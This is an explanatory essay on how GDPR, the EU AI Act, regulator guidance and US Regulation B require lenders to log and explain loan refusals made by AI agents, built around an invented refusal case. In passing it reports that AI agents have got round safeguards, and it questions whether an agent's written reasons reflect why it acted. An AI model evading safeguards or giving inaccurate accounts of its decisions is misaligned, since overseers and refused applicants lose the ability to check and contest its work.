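Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and complexity does not excuse the controller from explaining. A lender that cannot explain a decision it chose to automate is therefore in breach, even if nobody fully understands how language models reach their outputs.

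In paragraph 62, the Court also told the Vienna court that, for profiling like the agency's, it might be sufficient to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. Such a statement is a *counterfactual*. Wachter and Mittelstadt, with Chris Russell, had proposed counterfactuals as explanations in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, soon after denying that the GDPR required an explanation of individual decisions. Counterfactuals are short, disclose little about the model, and suggest what the person could do next. A national court could accept this method, but the Court did not require it.

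The Court's answer on verification was less complete. It held that the right to check whether personal data are correct comes from the opening words of Article 15(1), which give access to the data, rather than from the provision on logic. It also held that if the agency's actual profile of CK differed from the score it had disclosed, she could demand the actual profile and an explanation of the difference. But it did not say that a person must be able to test the explanation itself. CK can find out that the agency has her date of birth wrong, but she has to rely on a regulator or a court to discover that a plausible account of how the agency used that date is false.

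Detailed records matter most under the GDPR in that situation, because a regulator can use the log to show that the lender's letter was wrong.

The ruling settled most of the scholarly dispute in favour of Selbst and Powles. The Court used their reasoning in substance, interpreting "meaningful" in light of the rights that the information serves. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi were right that Article 22(3) contains no right to an explanation, and the Court did not read one into it. It found the right in Article 15, under which people must request the explanation. A lender may comply with Article 15 without attaching an explanation to its refusal letters, but it must be able to produce one on request.

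### Trade secrets and other people's data

Austrian law had allowed companies, as a rule, to refuse access whenever it would reveal a business secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules this out because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. Under paragraph 76 of the judgment, a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which weighs those interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The outcome can be partial disclosure, but should not be a refusal to provide anything.

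The lender might want to keep its 35% and 40% thresholds secret so that applicants can't tailor their figures to them. It can submit the thresholds to the regulator and argue that they should stay secret. Until the regulator decides, the lender must still give the applicant as much of the explanation as it can without revealing them. If the note about the employment gap quotes a former manager by name, it also contains someone else's personal data. The lender could usually remove the name and disclose the rest.

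According to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade*, the judgment leaves open when and how a controller should consult the authority. A company that receives hundreds of requests can hardly send each one to a regulator, and regulators would not want it to. A sensible approach is to settle the question once for each type of decision, and to keep the secret material separate from the rest of the record so that the lender can hand it over on its own.

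### How courts and regulators applied the ruling

National authorities took the judgment to require an explanation of the individual case. Within two weeks, the Austrian regulator, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), told the financial services trade body that a blanket description of scoring methods would probably not be enough and that the answer must relate specifically to the person asking. It warned that it could fine companies that fell short. Such an individual answer goes well beyond the aggregate weights in WP251, though the regulator still recommended those guidelines as an aid.

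A German court produced the most detailed list so far. In late 2025 the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden decided the case that had led to the 2023 *SCHUFA* judgment. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the claimant had applied for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", although SCHUFA held no negative entries about her payments. The court held that SCHUFA had to tell her:

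- which kinds of personal data it had actually used, and whether they included data about her neighbourhood;
- why those data help to predict repayment;
- how the factors ranked, starting with the one that influenced the score most;
- how changes in individual items would have altered the score;
- why 85.96% counted as high risk.

SCHUFA could keep its formula and comparison groups secret. Abstract or general information was not enough, however, according to a summary of the court's press release by the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland. The judgment was open to appeal and let the regulator choose how to enforce it, so the list is not settled law. But it shows how far a court may go when it takes "actually applied" literally. A scoring company can rank its factors because it knows their weights, but a lender has no such weights to consult if its agent weighed a payment ratio against a paragraph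 of free text.

LG Bayreuth (2025), a regional court in Bavaria, had already taken a similar view in April, when it required a credit agency to say which inputs had affected a score, how, and with what weight. It awarded the claimant €3,000 for non-material harm but rejected other parts of her claim.

The Federal Administrative Court in Vienna decided a separate case on 28 May 2025. The trade publication PPC Land's *Austrian court mandates greater transparency in automated credit decisions* (2025) describes a credit agency that had answered an access request with three pages, denied making any automated decisions and claimed to hold no specific scores for the complainant. The proceedings showed that it had sent companies a score of 2.02, indicating "very good creditworthiness". The court found the agency's explanation of its logic inadequate and its description of its purposes too vague for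 a person to tell which data served credit checks and which served marketing. It rejected the trade-secret defence because the agency had not identified the secrets or submitted them to the court despite repeated requests. The court gave the agency four weeks to comply.

The purposes matter when an agent can access many data sources. If the lender bought address data for marketing and the agent opened it during a credit check, the action log would record a use the lender may have no right to make.

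A poor explanation can lead to a large fine even when no court is involved. On 30 September 2025, Hamburg's data protection commissioner announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company whose systems had automatically rejected credit card applications from several customers with good credit. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. The commissioner reduced the fine because the company cooperated and improved its procedures. The case resembles the invented loan refusal because in both, a lender decided about its own applicants and then failed to say why.

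When two companies contribute to a decision, both may have to explain it. In September 2025 the Austrian regulator ruled on a complaint from a man who could not get an electricity contract after an automated credit check by the agency KSV1870. The privacy organisation noyb (2025), which supported the complaint, reports that the agency and the energy company must each explain their decisions. The operative part of the ruling, which noyb (2025) published, finds that KSV1870 had failed to tell the man that it made automated decisions.

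Other rulings narrow the right. On 11 June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), Austria's highest administrative court, held that a person can demand the logic behind an automated decision only if a specific decision of that kind was made about them. A mail-order company had looked up the complainant's score in April 2019, and a poor score could have led its system to refuse payment by instalments. The lower court had treated that possibility as enough, but the higher court overturned its judgment because nobody had established that any such decision took place. In Germany, OLG Nürnberg (2025), an appeal court, held that the person affected must prove an unlawful automated decision. It did not require the credit agency to supply the facts, reasoning that the agency knows no more than the person about how its clients decide.

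These limits should seldom help a lender that runs its own agent, because the lender made the decision and its log contains a time-stamped refusal. A good log therefore helps the applicant by proving the fact on which the right depends, but it is hard for the applicant to use because the lender holds it.

In a second judgment on the same day, the Austrian court held that general economic statistics used to calculate a score are not the applicant's personal data. PPC Land's *Statistical credit score inputs fall outside GDPR, Austrian court rules* (2026) notes that the court left open whether a company must disclose them as part of explaining the logic. By the same reasoning, the lender's policy is not the applicant's personal data, so the applicant cannot demand a copy of it on that ground. The lender must still explain how it applied the policy, which is hard to do without revealing the relevant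 part.

The history of these cases partly supports Edwards and Veale. CK won a final judgment in 2019 over a contract worth €10 a month and was still trying to enforce it more than five years later. The woman in the Wiesbaden case waited over seven years. An explanation that late does not help anyone get a loan, but both cases produced rules that later applicants can use without going to court.

### Testing the log of the loan refusal

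Suppose the refused applicant asks the lender under Article 15 for the logic of its decision, and the lender has only the action log. Together, the rulings require the lender to provide the elements in the left-hand column below.

| What the applicant must get | What the action log contributes | What the lender has to add |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The personal data used | Supplies a list of what the agent retrieved, but only evidence that any item counted | Which of the items affected the refusal |
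| How they were used | Supplies the figures behind the 38.75% | The meaning of the ratio under the policy, and the part played by the note |
| The procedure actually applied | Evidence that the agent looked up the policy and in what order it worked | The policy wording, and how the agent used its judgement |
| Significance and consequences | Supplies the outcome | What the refusal means for the applicant, such as when they can reapply |
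| An intelligible account | Nothing | A short text in plain language |
| A means of checking the data | Supplies the values the agent received | A readable copy, with the source of each item |
| A means of contesting | Nothing directly, though a reviewer will need the log | A contact, and a person with authority to change the decision |

The log is most useful for checking accuracy. The agent received a figure of €620 for existing debts. If at least €90 of that was for a loan the applicant had already repaid, the correct total would be €840 or less, and the policy would have required approval. The applicant can spot this error only if the lender discloses the figure and its components. The log also shows whether the error came from the credit agency or arose later, so the applicant knows whom to ask for a correction.

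The log is weakest as evidence of which data the agent used, because an entry showing that the agent opened a document does not prove that the document affected the decision. If the log is complete and the agent never opened a document, the document cannot have influenced the decision unless the same information reached the agent some other way. A lender can therefore use its log to rule data out with some confidence, but not to establish which of the remaining data affected the decision.

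The lender could instead give counterfactuals, as the Court suggested, and it can calculate some of them from the policy. The agent would have approved the loan with an instalment of €220 or less, existing payments of €530 or less, or a net income of about €2,660. These statements are useful to the applicant, and a court might accept them. But they only describe what would have taken the application out of the band of judgement. They don't explain why the agent refused it inside the band, where the policy also allowed approval. To learn whether the agent would have approved the same application without the note, the lender would have to run the decision again.

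With the trace as well as the log, the lender could write something like this:

> We used your net monthly income (€2,400), your payments on existing debts (€620, from your credit file) and the instalment on the new loan (€310). Together the payments would take 38.75% of your income. We approve applications up to 35% and refuse those above 40%. Between those limits, our automated system decides each case. We would have approved a loan with an instalment of €220 or less. The system also read a note on your file about a gap in your employment.

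This letter is concise, and every sentence is true. But the applicant will want to know whether the note counted against them, and the lender cannot tell them. The lender could delete the last sentence to make the letter read better, but that might hide the actual reason for the refusal. The agent's written reasons mention only the ratio, but whether such text shows the procedure actually applied is a separate and difficult question.

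For future applicants, the lender could limit what the agent is allowed to read. SCHUFA similarly cut the possible factors in its score from more than 250 to 12. According to PwC Legal, the new model is designed to be easier for consumers to understand and for financial firms to explain. If the lending agent had no access to notes, the lender could use a complete log to prove that the employment gap played no part, and could leave one sentence out of the explanation. But the agent would also miss notes that favour the applicant, such as one recording that the gap was parental leave and that the applicant has since returned to the same job.

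## What the EU AI Act and data protection regulators require agents to log

The GDPR requires the lender to explain its refusal but does not specify which records it needs to do so. The AI Act requires high-risk systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, to be able to produce logs, and it requires the companies that supply and use these systems to keep the logs. A log can satisfy the Act without containing the reasons the lender owes the applicant, because the Act requires a different kind of record.

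### The AI Act's three logging articles

Article 12, in the text that the European Commission publishes, is a rule about design. For most systems it does not list the events to log. The system must be able to record whatever is relevant to three purposes, at a level of traceability that suits its intended use. For the lending agent, that might mean the following:

- To identify risks and substantial modifications, the log could record the versions of the model and the lending policy, failed requests for credit files, and any document the agent opened outside its permitted sources. A substantial modification is a change that the original compliance assessment did not foresee, and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose.
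- To support monitoring by the provider, the company that develops the system and supplies it under its own name, the log could record approvals, refusals and errors in a form that allows comparison over months.
- To support monitoring by the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, the log could record runs that stopped early, took an unusual path or went to a clerk.

A log with all these entries would show when the agent refused the loan and under which version of the policy, but it could still omit the reason. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, a guide for engineers, matches the three purposes to a record of each model output, checks for gradual changes in the system's behaviour, and monitoring of its operation, all of which an engineer could build without examining why a particular applicant was refused.

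There is a good argument that Article 12 also requires a credit system to log the data the agent used. The risks it refers to include risks to fundamental rights. In lending the obvious one is discrimination, which a provider can hardly detect without that data. The argument for logging reasons is weaker, because a provider can detect much discrimination by comparing outcomes between groups, without knowing why any particular person was refused.

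*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a 2026 paper, also interprets the article broadly. It argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors are not enough for high-risk work that people and AI systems share, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or oversight that nobody exercises. The article's phrase about suitable traceability gives this reading some support, but the article does not mention such records. Even a perfect record of how the agent and a clerk divided the work would not show how the agent interpreted the employment note.

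Article 12 only requires that a system can record events. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep automatically generated logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. A financial institution that already keeps governance documents under EU financial services law keeps the logs as part of them.

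A lender that builds its own agent is both provider and deployer. A lender that uses a general-purpose agent to assess credit is also both, because under Article 25 a company that gives a system a new high-risk purpose becomes its provider.

Both duties cover only the logs under the company's control, and an agent's model often runs on a vendor's computers. The lender controls the record of its credit file requests because they pass through its own systems. If the vendor withholds the chain of thought, the lender does not breach Article 26(6) by failing to keep it.

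None of these articles entitles the applicant to see a log. An authority can obtain one from the provider by making a reasoned request under Article 21, but the applicant has to rely on the GDPR or on the right to an explanation in Article 86.

### Requirements that Article 12 does not contain

Some commercial descriptions make Article 12 sound more demanding than it is. The vendor TensorTrail, on its page *EU AI Act Article 12*, offers to meet the article with a log of "every inference step", protected by hash chains and digital signatures. In a hash chain, each entry includes a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the entry before it, so altering an entry later leaves a visible mismatch.

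Article 12 does not mention hashes or signatures, so a lender does not break it merely by keeping logs without them. A lender still has sound reasons to buy a product that adds them, since the GDPR requires it to protect the personal data in its logs, and a log that its own staff could have edited unnoticed is weaker evidence in a dispute.

The article refers to "events" and does not require a full record of the model's reasoning either. If a provider decides that it needs some reasoning text to monitor a particular system, that text would belong in the log, but the article does not require this for every system.

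Another mistake is to apply Article 12(3) to all high-risk systems. It is the only part of Article 12 with a fixed list, and it covers only remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. It requires a log of the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input data that led to a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, a company's unfinished compliance notes, presents this list as the minimum for high-risk systems in general. A lender that followed those notes would try to record a reference database that its agent doesn't have, and might omit the policy version, which it needs.

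### The dates and the logging standard

According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the Act, Article 12 applies from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit assessment and recruitment. It applies from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the safety laws in Annex I already regulate, such as many medical devices. The lending agent must therefore comply by 2 December 2027.

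Engineers also lack a settled technical specification. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging for AI systems being drafted with a view to European adoption, was still a draft in 2025. Publication alone would not give it legal effect under the Act. A provider that follows a European standard is presumed to comply only once the Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and only with the requirements the standard covers. The standard would remain voluntary, so a provider could show in another way that its logs serve the three purposes. Anyone designing a log before the standard is cited should record which purpose each type of entry serves, because a supervisor will probably ask.

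Until the AI Act's logging duties apply, the main general duties about an agent's records come from data protection law. The Spanish and UK data protection regulators have both written about how that law applies to agents.

### The Spanish guidance on agents

Spain's data protection authority, the Agencia Española de Protección de Datos (AEPD), published *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman. At 71 pages, it is the more detailed of the two regulators' publications on agents. The AEPD calls it an "introductory study", and it isn't binding. But it interprets GDPR duties that are, so a Spanish company that ignored the advice would need a good explanation of how else it met them.

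To work out who is responsible for the personal data an agent handles, the AEPD recommends asking who would be responsible if an employee or an outside firm did the same work. In its example, an organisation should analyse an agent that books business trips much as it would an office assistant or a travel agency. The organisation remains the controller, and a company that supplies the whole agent as a service is usually a processor, which handles the data on the controller's behalf. The controller must document how data flow through the agent and identify each outside party and its role.

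The AEPD also treats the agent's degree of autonomy as the controller's choice, and the controller must document that choice and justify it with evidence. The invented lender would have to record why it let the agent decide alone even in the band of judgement.

The AEPD's advice on traceability goes well beyond Article 12. It wants controllers to be able to trace where a piece of data came from, when the agent obtained it, who or what changed it, and why the agent used it or passed it on. This involves logging the information that each reasoning process handled, the sources it consulted and the services it used, with inputs and outputs. One purpose is to have evidence of what data the intermediate steps used, particularly any health data or other sensitive categories. If the lender's employment note mentioned an illness, such a log would show that the agent received that text.

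Such a log would also help with what the AEPD calls compounding errors. For example, an agent might send a badly worded query to a database, receive incomplete data, treat them as complete and draw a false conclusion that later steps rely on. The error may not be visible in the final output, but a reviewer who has the query and its result on record can find the step where it began.

The AEPD separately recommends an "integrity-controlled record" of responsibilities, decisions, actions and operating events. Signatures or hash chains could provide the integrity control, but the AEPD does not prescribe a technique.

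The AEPD's guidance uses "Chain-of-thoughts" for the whole process by which an agent divides a problem into steps and carries them out with different tools and systems, not for the text a model writes as intermediate reasoning. Others would call this process a pipeline or workflow, and an action log records much of it. The guidance suggests giving people information about "intermediate events in the Chain-of-thoughts", which would therefore mean something like "we checked your credit file, then our lending policy". It lists this among the measures a controller can take beyond the GDPR's mandatory minimum.

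To explain an agent's decisions, the AEPD relies more on testing than on the agent's own account. It recommends auditing both the model and the complete agent by inspecting the code and data flows and by running tests with known correct results. It also suggests recording the inputs to a decision, the data passed between steps and the settings that control randomness, so that the controller can test the agent again with the same values. The AEPD warns that small differences, even a delayed reply from another system, can change what an agent does, so a controller that has not recorded these details may be unable to reproduce the decision.

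The AEPD is equally concerned about logging too much. Logs can protect people by making actions auditable, but they can also leak, or be used to monitor staff and customers or to adjust models. The risk is greatest where several tasks share one component. If the lender used the same model service for loans, complaints and staff travel, the service's log would gradually collect prompts about all three. The AEPD advises recording only the origin and type of each request in the shared component's log, and keeping the content in a separate log for each activity. The lender would then have one place to look when an applicant asks for their data, which matters because the AEPD expects controllers to design logs so that people can exercise their rights over the data in them.

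The AEPD suggests limiting the disclosure of explanations about an agent's reasoning or operating rules, so that outsiders cannot extract confidential information through clever questions. This is in tension with the duty to explain, because a lender could cite it when refusing to tell an applicant how the 35% and 40% thresholds work. Doing so would go beyond the advice, which concerns people probing a live system and cannot override Article 15. But the guidance does not explain how to reconcile protecting confidential information with explaining decisions.

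### The ICO's January report

None of the documents in which the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) discusses agents is yet a final rule. The ICO presented its January 2026 *Tech futures* report as "early thoughts" and left its regulatory expectations for a later code of practice.

In *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report, the ICO writes that agents "are not and should not be considered as legal entities", even if organisations try to blame them for errors. Developers and deployers decide whether to deploy an agent and how much risk to accept, even though they may not fully control its behaviour.

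The ICO is less certain about traceability. It notes that tools already let organisations review an agent's actions live or afterwards, but it doubts whether people will be able to monitor a growing number of agents. Organisations may need other agents to supervise them. The ICO also notes that splitting a task among several specialised agents may produce more accurate results but make it harder to tell which data the system used and where it made its decision.

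The report gives the example of a lettings company whose agent uses incorrect information to assess a prospective tenant. The company can trace the error if the agent draws only on approved sources, but if the agent searches widely and adds its own inferences, the company may struggle to find the original mistake or everything that followed from it. The tenant's right to correct the data is then of little use, because correcting the source would leave the inferences in place.

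The ICO also expects that agents may have to document their own decisions, and that the documentation would need to be "readable, verifiable and accurate". The lending agent's written reasons are readable, and anyone can verify the 38.75% from the log, but the ICO does not suggest how an organisation could check that such reasons accurately explain the refusal.

### The draft guidance on automated decisions

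The ICO's draft guidance on Articles 22A to 22D, the UK's new rules on automated decisions, comes closest to connecting logs with explanations, though it is not specifically about agents. The ICO published the draft on 31 March 2026 and closed the consultation on 29 May (ICO, 2026). The law firm Edwin Coe expected the final version later in the year (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*), but in mid-November the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described the regulator's products on AI and automated decisions as "forthcoming". The older guidance stays available until the new text is final (ICO, *Automated decision-making, including profiling*, 2026).

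In ICO guidance, "must" marks a legal requirement and "should" marks what the regulator expects organisations to do to meet one. The distinction is useful here. Under ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), the part of the draft on safeguards, an organisation must:

- explain how and why it reached the decision about the specific person, without simply repeating its privacy notice;
- understand the rules that apply to its automated decisions, or the factors that influenced them, well enough to explain them;
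- give a concise rationale for the decision;
- tell the person how to respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome.

The organisation should also use a system with an audit trail of the key decision points behind the decision, or of the factors considered at those points. It should understand why the system rejected any alternatives it considered. It should be able to verify the results, and should keep a record of how a human reviewed the decision.

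In the draft's loan example, the applicant might need to know which data the lender processed, the period the data covered, what the system decided and which risk factors it identified. A good action log would supply the data, the period and the decision, but the risk factors are harder to get from it. If a UK lender had made the invented refusal, the key decision point would be when the agent, with a ratio between 35% and 40%, chose refusal over approval. The ICO would expect the lender to understand why the agent did not approve the loan, and neither the log nor the trace shows that.

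The draft also affects when an explanation is due. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, the applicant has to ask for one, while the ICO treats information about the decision as something the organisation must provide without being asked. The lender would then need to be able to explain every automated refusal, and could not wait for a request before reconstructing a run. When someone challenges a decision, the organisation has one month to act, or three in complex cases.

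Organisations that keep a human in the process also need records. Burges Salmon's *Automated decision making ICO consults on new guidance following DUAA reforms* notes that the ICO's draft guidance stresses documenting how and when people took part. Occasional spot checks do not count as meaningful involvement, because they leave the other decisions unchecked.

### The call for evidence

On 8 October 2026 the ICO opened a call for evidence on AI agents. Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", as quoted in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026). The ICO had also contacted several developers after reports of agents getting round safeguards, according to *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026).

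The UK ICO's call covered six themes: security, transparency, accountability, automated decisions, fairness and purpose, and lawfulness. Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO puts 30 questions to AI agent builders before November 20*, reports that its 30 questions dealt with tamper-evident logs, six-part identifiers for agents, and isolating sessions from one another. Reliable identifiers would matter to a lender with several agents, since a log that attributes every action to one shared account cannot show which agent refused a loan.

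The ICO's call for evidence, which closed on 20 November, asked about tamper-evident logs but created no duties. Its questions show what the ICO may cover later. Rijo (2026) reports in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* that the answers will feed into a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. The ICO's *Next steps* confirms that the code will have implications for agents. Courts and the regulator must take a statutory code into account where relevant, so the code will carry more weight than any of the ICO's current documents on agents.

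### Six types of explanation

The ICO's most practical tool for judging a log is *Explaining decisions made with AI*, guidance it wrote with the Alan Turing Institute before modern agents existed. The draft dates from December 2019 and the final version from 2020. At the launch, the ICO cited research with citizens' juries, in which most participants thought that where a human would normally explain a decision, an AI system's explanation should be similar. By that standard, a refused loan applicant should get roughly the explanation a competent loan officer would have given.

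The guidance sets out good practice and is not a statutory code. It divides explanations into six types, and an action log can support some of them much better than others.

| Type | What the person should learn | What the lending agent's action log can contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale | Why the system reached this outcome, in plain language | Part: the inputs and the refusal, but not how the agent weighed them |
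| Responsibility | Who developed and manages the system, and whom to ask for a human review | Little: which agent acted and whether a clerk took part |
| Data | Which data the organisation used in this decision, and how | Most: each item's source, value and time of retrieval, but not its effect |
| Fairness | What the organisation did to avoid bias, and whether it treated the person equitably | Nothing from one run; many logs together allow comparisons between applicants |
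| Safety and performance | How the organisation makes the system accurate, reliable and secure | Part: errors and failed tool calls in this run, but no test results |
| Impact | How the organisation considered and monitored the effects on people and society | Little: the outcome, but no assessment of its consequences |

The log provides the most information about data and the least about the organisation's own work, such as testing for bias or assigning responsibility. The lender can easily fill those gaps from other documents, using text it writes once and reuses. Rationale is harder to supply because the lender needs a new one for each applicant and no other document contains it. The guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute mainly covers models that turn a fixed set of inputs into a prediction, for which analysts can estimate how much each input contributed. These estimates are harder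 to produce and interpret for the lending agent.

### Where the regulators agree and what they leave open

The AEPD and the ICO agree that an organisation is responsible for what its agent does. Both want the organisation to be able to trace personal data through the agent's intermediate steps, and both expect human reviewers to have the information and authority to change a decision. A lender can safely design its records around these points now, even though the ICO's guidance is unfinished.

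The data protection regulators are less clear about how much to record. The AEPD asks for the inputs and outputs of every reasoning process, but also for as little personal data in the logs as possible. In its draft, the ICO limits the audit trail to "key" decision points but doesn't explain how to recognise them. A developer can point to the line where a conventional program compares the ratio with the threshold, but in the lending agent, the choice between approval and refusal may happen within a single model output, with no intermediate event to log.

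Neither regulator settles whether reasoning text counts as evidence of why an agent acted. The AEPD uses the term for something else, and says that a language model does not really "reason" but reproduces ways of dividing up tasks that it absorbed in training. The ICO's January report mentions chain of thought as a technique for improving accuracy, not as evidence of why an agent acted. Under the ICO's draft guidance, a lender could argue that the agent's written reasons record the factors it considered, but the lender should also be able to verify the result. The action log is enough if that means checking that 38.75% falls between the two thresholds, but the lender needs evidence beyond the log and the agent's written reasons if it means checking that the employment note played no part.

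## Reasons owed to customers and records owed to supervisors in finance

American lenders have had to tell applicants why they were refused credit since the 1970s, and supervisors have inspected the books of banks and brokers for much longer. Most of these rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, though none were written with language models in mind. A lender can give its reasons in one line of a letter, but the records firms must keep can run to millions of entries, few of which the customer will ever see.

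### Specific reasons under Regulation B

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age, and entitles refused applicants to a statement of reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B. The lender gives the reasons in a letter called an *adverse-action notice*, which it owes whether a clerk, a scorecard or an agent made the decision. Human involvement, which is often decisive under the GDPR and *SCHUFA*, therefore does not affect this duty.

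The lender must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it can give its reasons in that notice or tell the applicant that they may request them within 60 days. It must then supply the reasons within 30 days of a request. A lender that waits for a request may be writing down its reasons 90 days after the refusal, so it needs a record that still shows what they were.

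The reasons must be specific and include the principal ones. Under section 1002.9(b)(2) of the regulation, a lender cannot merely state that the decision followed its internal standards or policies, or that the applicant did not reach a qualifying score. Both statements are true of many refusals, but neither identifies which fact about the applicant led to the refusal. In the invented loan case, "you did not meet our lending policy" would also be misleading, because the policy allowed the agent to approve the loan at 38.75%.

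The CFPB's official interpretation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason. It sets no fixed number of reasons, though more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against someone, so it can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

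A US notice doesn't have to give weights, thresholds or what would have changed the outcome, so an applicant learns much less than under *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied. But the lender must state the correct factor for every refusal, including those that nobody disputes.

The CFPB describes acceptable ways for lenders with a scoring system to find the principal reasons. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for existing debts and 15 for employment history, while those who barely passed averaged 35 and 18. The applicant fell short by 15 points on existing debts and 3 on employment history, so existing debts come first. The lender could also compare the applicant with everyone who applied, or use another method that gives substantially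 similar results. The lending agent doesn't produce points for each factor, so the lender can't make these comparisons.

The other kind of system in the comment is "judgmental", meaning that a person weighs the file. The reasons must then relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. The drafters had in mind a loan officer, who could be asked afterwards what had mattered. Asking an agent a similar question produces new text, and whether that text is reliable is a separate problem.

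### Sample reasons and the closest box

Most lenders use prewritten reasons. The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains sample forms, and a lender that uses them properly satisfies the duty to state reasons. The first form has a checklist of 23 reasons, such as "length of employment" and "bankruptcy", and a last line marked "Other, specify". Lending software usually stores reasons like these as numbered codes and prints the matching text in the letter.

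A lender does not satisfy the notice requirement by ticking the nearest box on the sample form when none of the listed reasons fits. Appendix C to Regulation B gives the example of a lender that considers references only from banks. Its letter should say "insufficient bank references", because the form's broader "insufficient credit references" would suggest that a reference from a finance company might have helped. The lender should add its own reason to the list or write it under "Other".

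If existing lending software accepts only fixed codes, an agent connected to it has to choose the closest one, which the appendix forbids. The stored code will look normal, so a reviewer who sees only the code can't tell that it was a poor fit. The interface needs a free-text option, and the record should keep the agent's original wording alongside the code.

The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires further disclosures when a lender relies on a report from a credit agency. The lender must name the agency, tell the applicant how to get a free copy of the report, and disclose any credit score it used, along with the key factors that lowered the score. The lender must still give the reasons ECOA requires. If late payments on the report led to the refusal, it must give late payments as the reason, not just say that it consulted a report.

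### The circulars on complex models

In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB applied these rules to AI in two circulars, which are policy statements addressed to the agencies that enforce consumer credit law. The first, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), concluded that a lender owes the same notice however complex its algorithm, and that failing to understand the technology is no excuse.

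The second, the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), dealt with accuracy. Lenders had begun to use data that applicants would not expect to matter and that the sample checklist did not cover. In one of the bureau's examples, an algorithm rejects an applicant because of their profession. "Income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably not be an adequate reason, even if the lender treated the profession as a guide to future income. In another, a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where they shop. "Purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender would have to give details such as the type of shop or goods.

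Both circulars were among the 67 guidance documents that the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) gives three grounds. The bureau wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and reduced the burden on companies, it had less use for guidance because it was cutting back enforcement, and it did not think anyone's reliance on the documents justified keeping them. The notice adds that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final".

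The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), which advises lawyers acting for consumers, argued that little had changed. As NCLC (2025) pointed out, the statute, the regulation and the official interpretation all stayed in force, and courts can still adopt the circulars' reasoning if they find it persuasive. NCLC also wrote that the notice criticised no specific interpretation. That is slightly too strong, since a footnote criticises two, though neither concerns adverse-action notices.

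The texts support this reading, though NCLC has an interest in it. Appendix C bans ticking the closest box, and the official interpretation requires lenders to disclose the actual reason even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant. Only the worked examples about professions and shopping have disappeared. A lender could now argue that "income insufficient" is an acceptable description of a profession, but it would have to explain why that isn't simply the closest box.

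Enforcement risk changed more than the rule did. The bureau announced that it would limit enforcement to what statute requires and not prioritise action against companies that departed from the withdrawn guidance. Other federal agencies, the states and private claimants can still bring cases. Applicants have five years to sue, according to the Federal Register's *Equal Credit Opportunity (Regulation B)* (2011), so a lender that relaxes its notices today could have to defend them after the bureau's priorities change.

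### What changed in 2026

The CFPB amended Regulation B on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July, but did not change the rule on specific reasons. According to the law firm Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026), the amendments remove the provisions supporting disparate-impact liability, narrow the ban on discouraging applicants, and restrict some credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. Disparate-impact liability covers practices that look neutral but harm a protected group more than others. The bureau received about 64,500 comments and acknowledged that most opposed the change.

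A lender's stated reasons may matter more now that claimants can no longer rely on unequal outcomes under the federal regulation. A claimant will need evidence that the lender treated them differently because of a protected characteristic, and the stated reason is often the first such evidence. PYMNTS's *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Federal Reserve warned in November that rent and employment records can lead to unfair lending by standing in for characteristics a lender may not use.

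States are adding their own duties. Crosman (2026) reports in *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* that Colorado's SB 26-189 will require banks to show customers all the data that AI used to deny a loan. The state's Department of Law has since adopted rules that extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado's AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026).

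An action log lists what the agent retrieved, so it is much better suited to Colorado's duty to disclose the data used than to the federal duty to give reasons. The two disclosures could also conflict. For example, a Colorado applicant might find an employment note among the data the AI used but no mention of employment in the adverse-action notice.

### Human review under the Consumer Credit Directive

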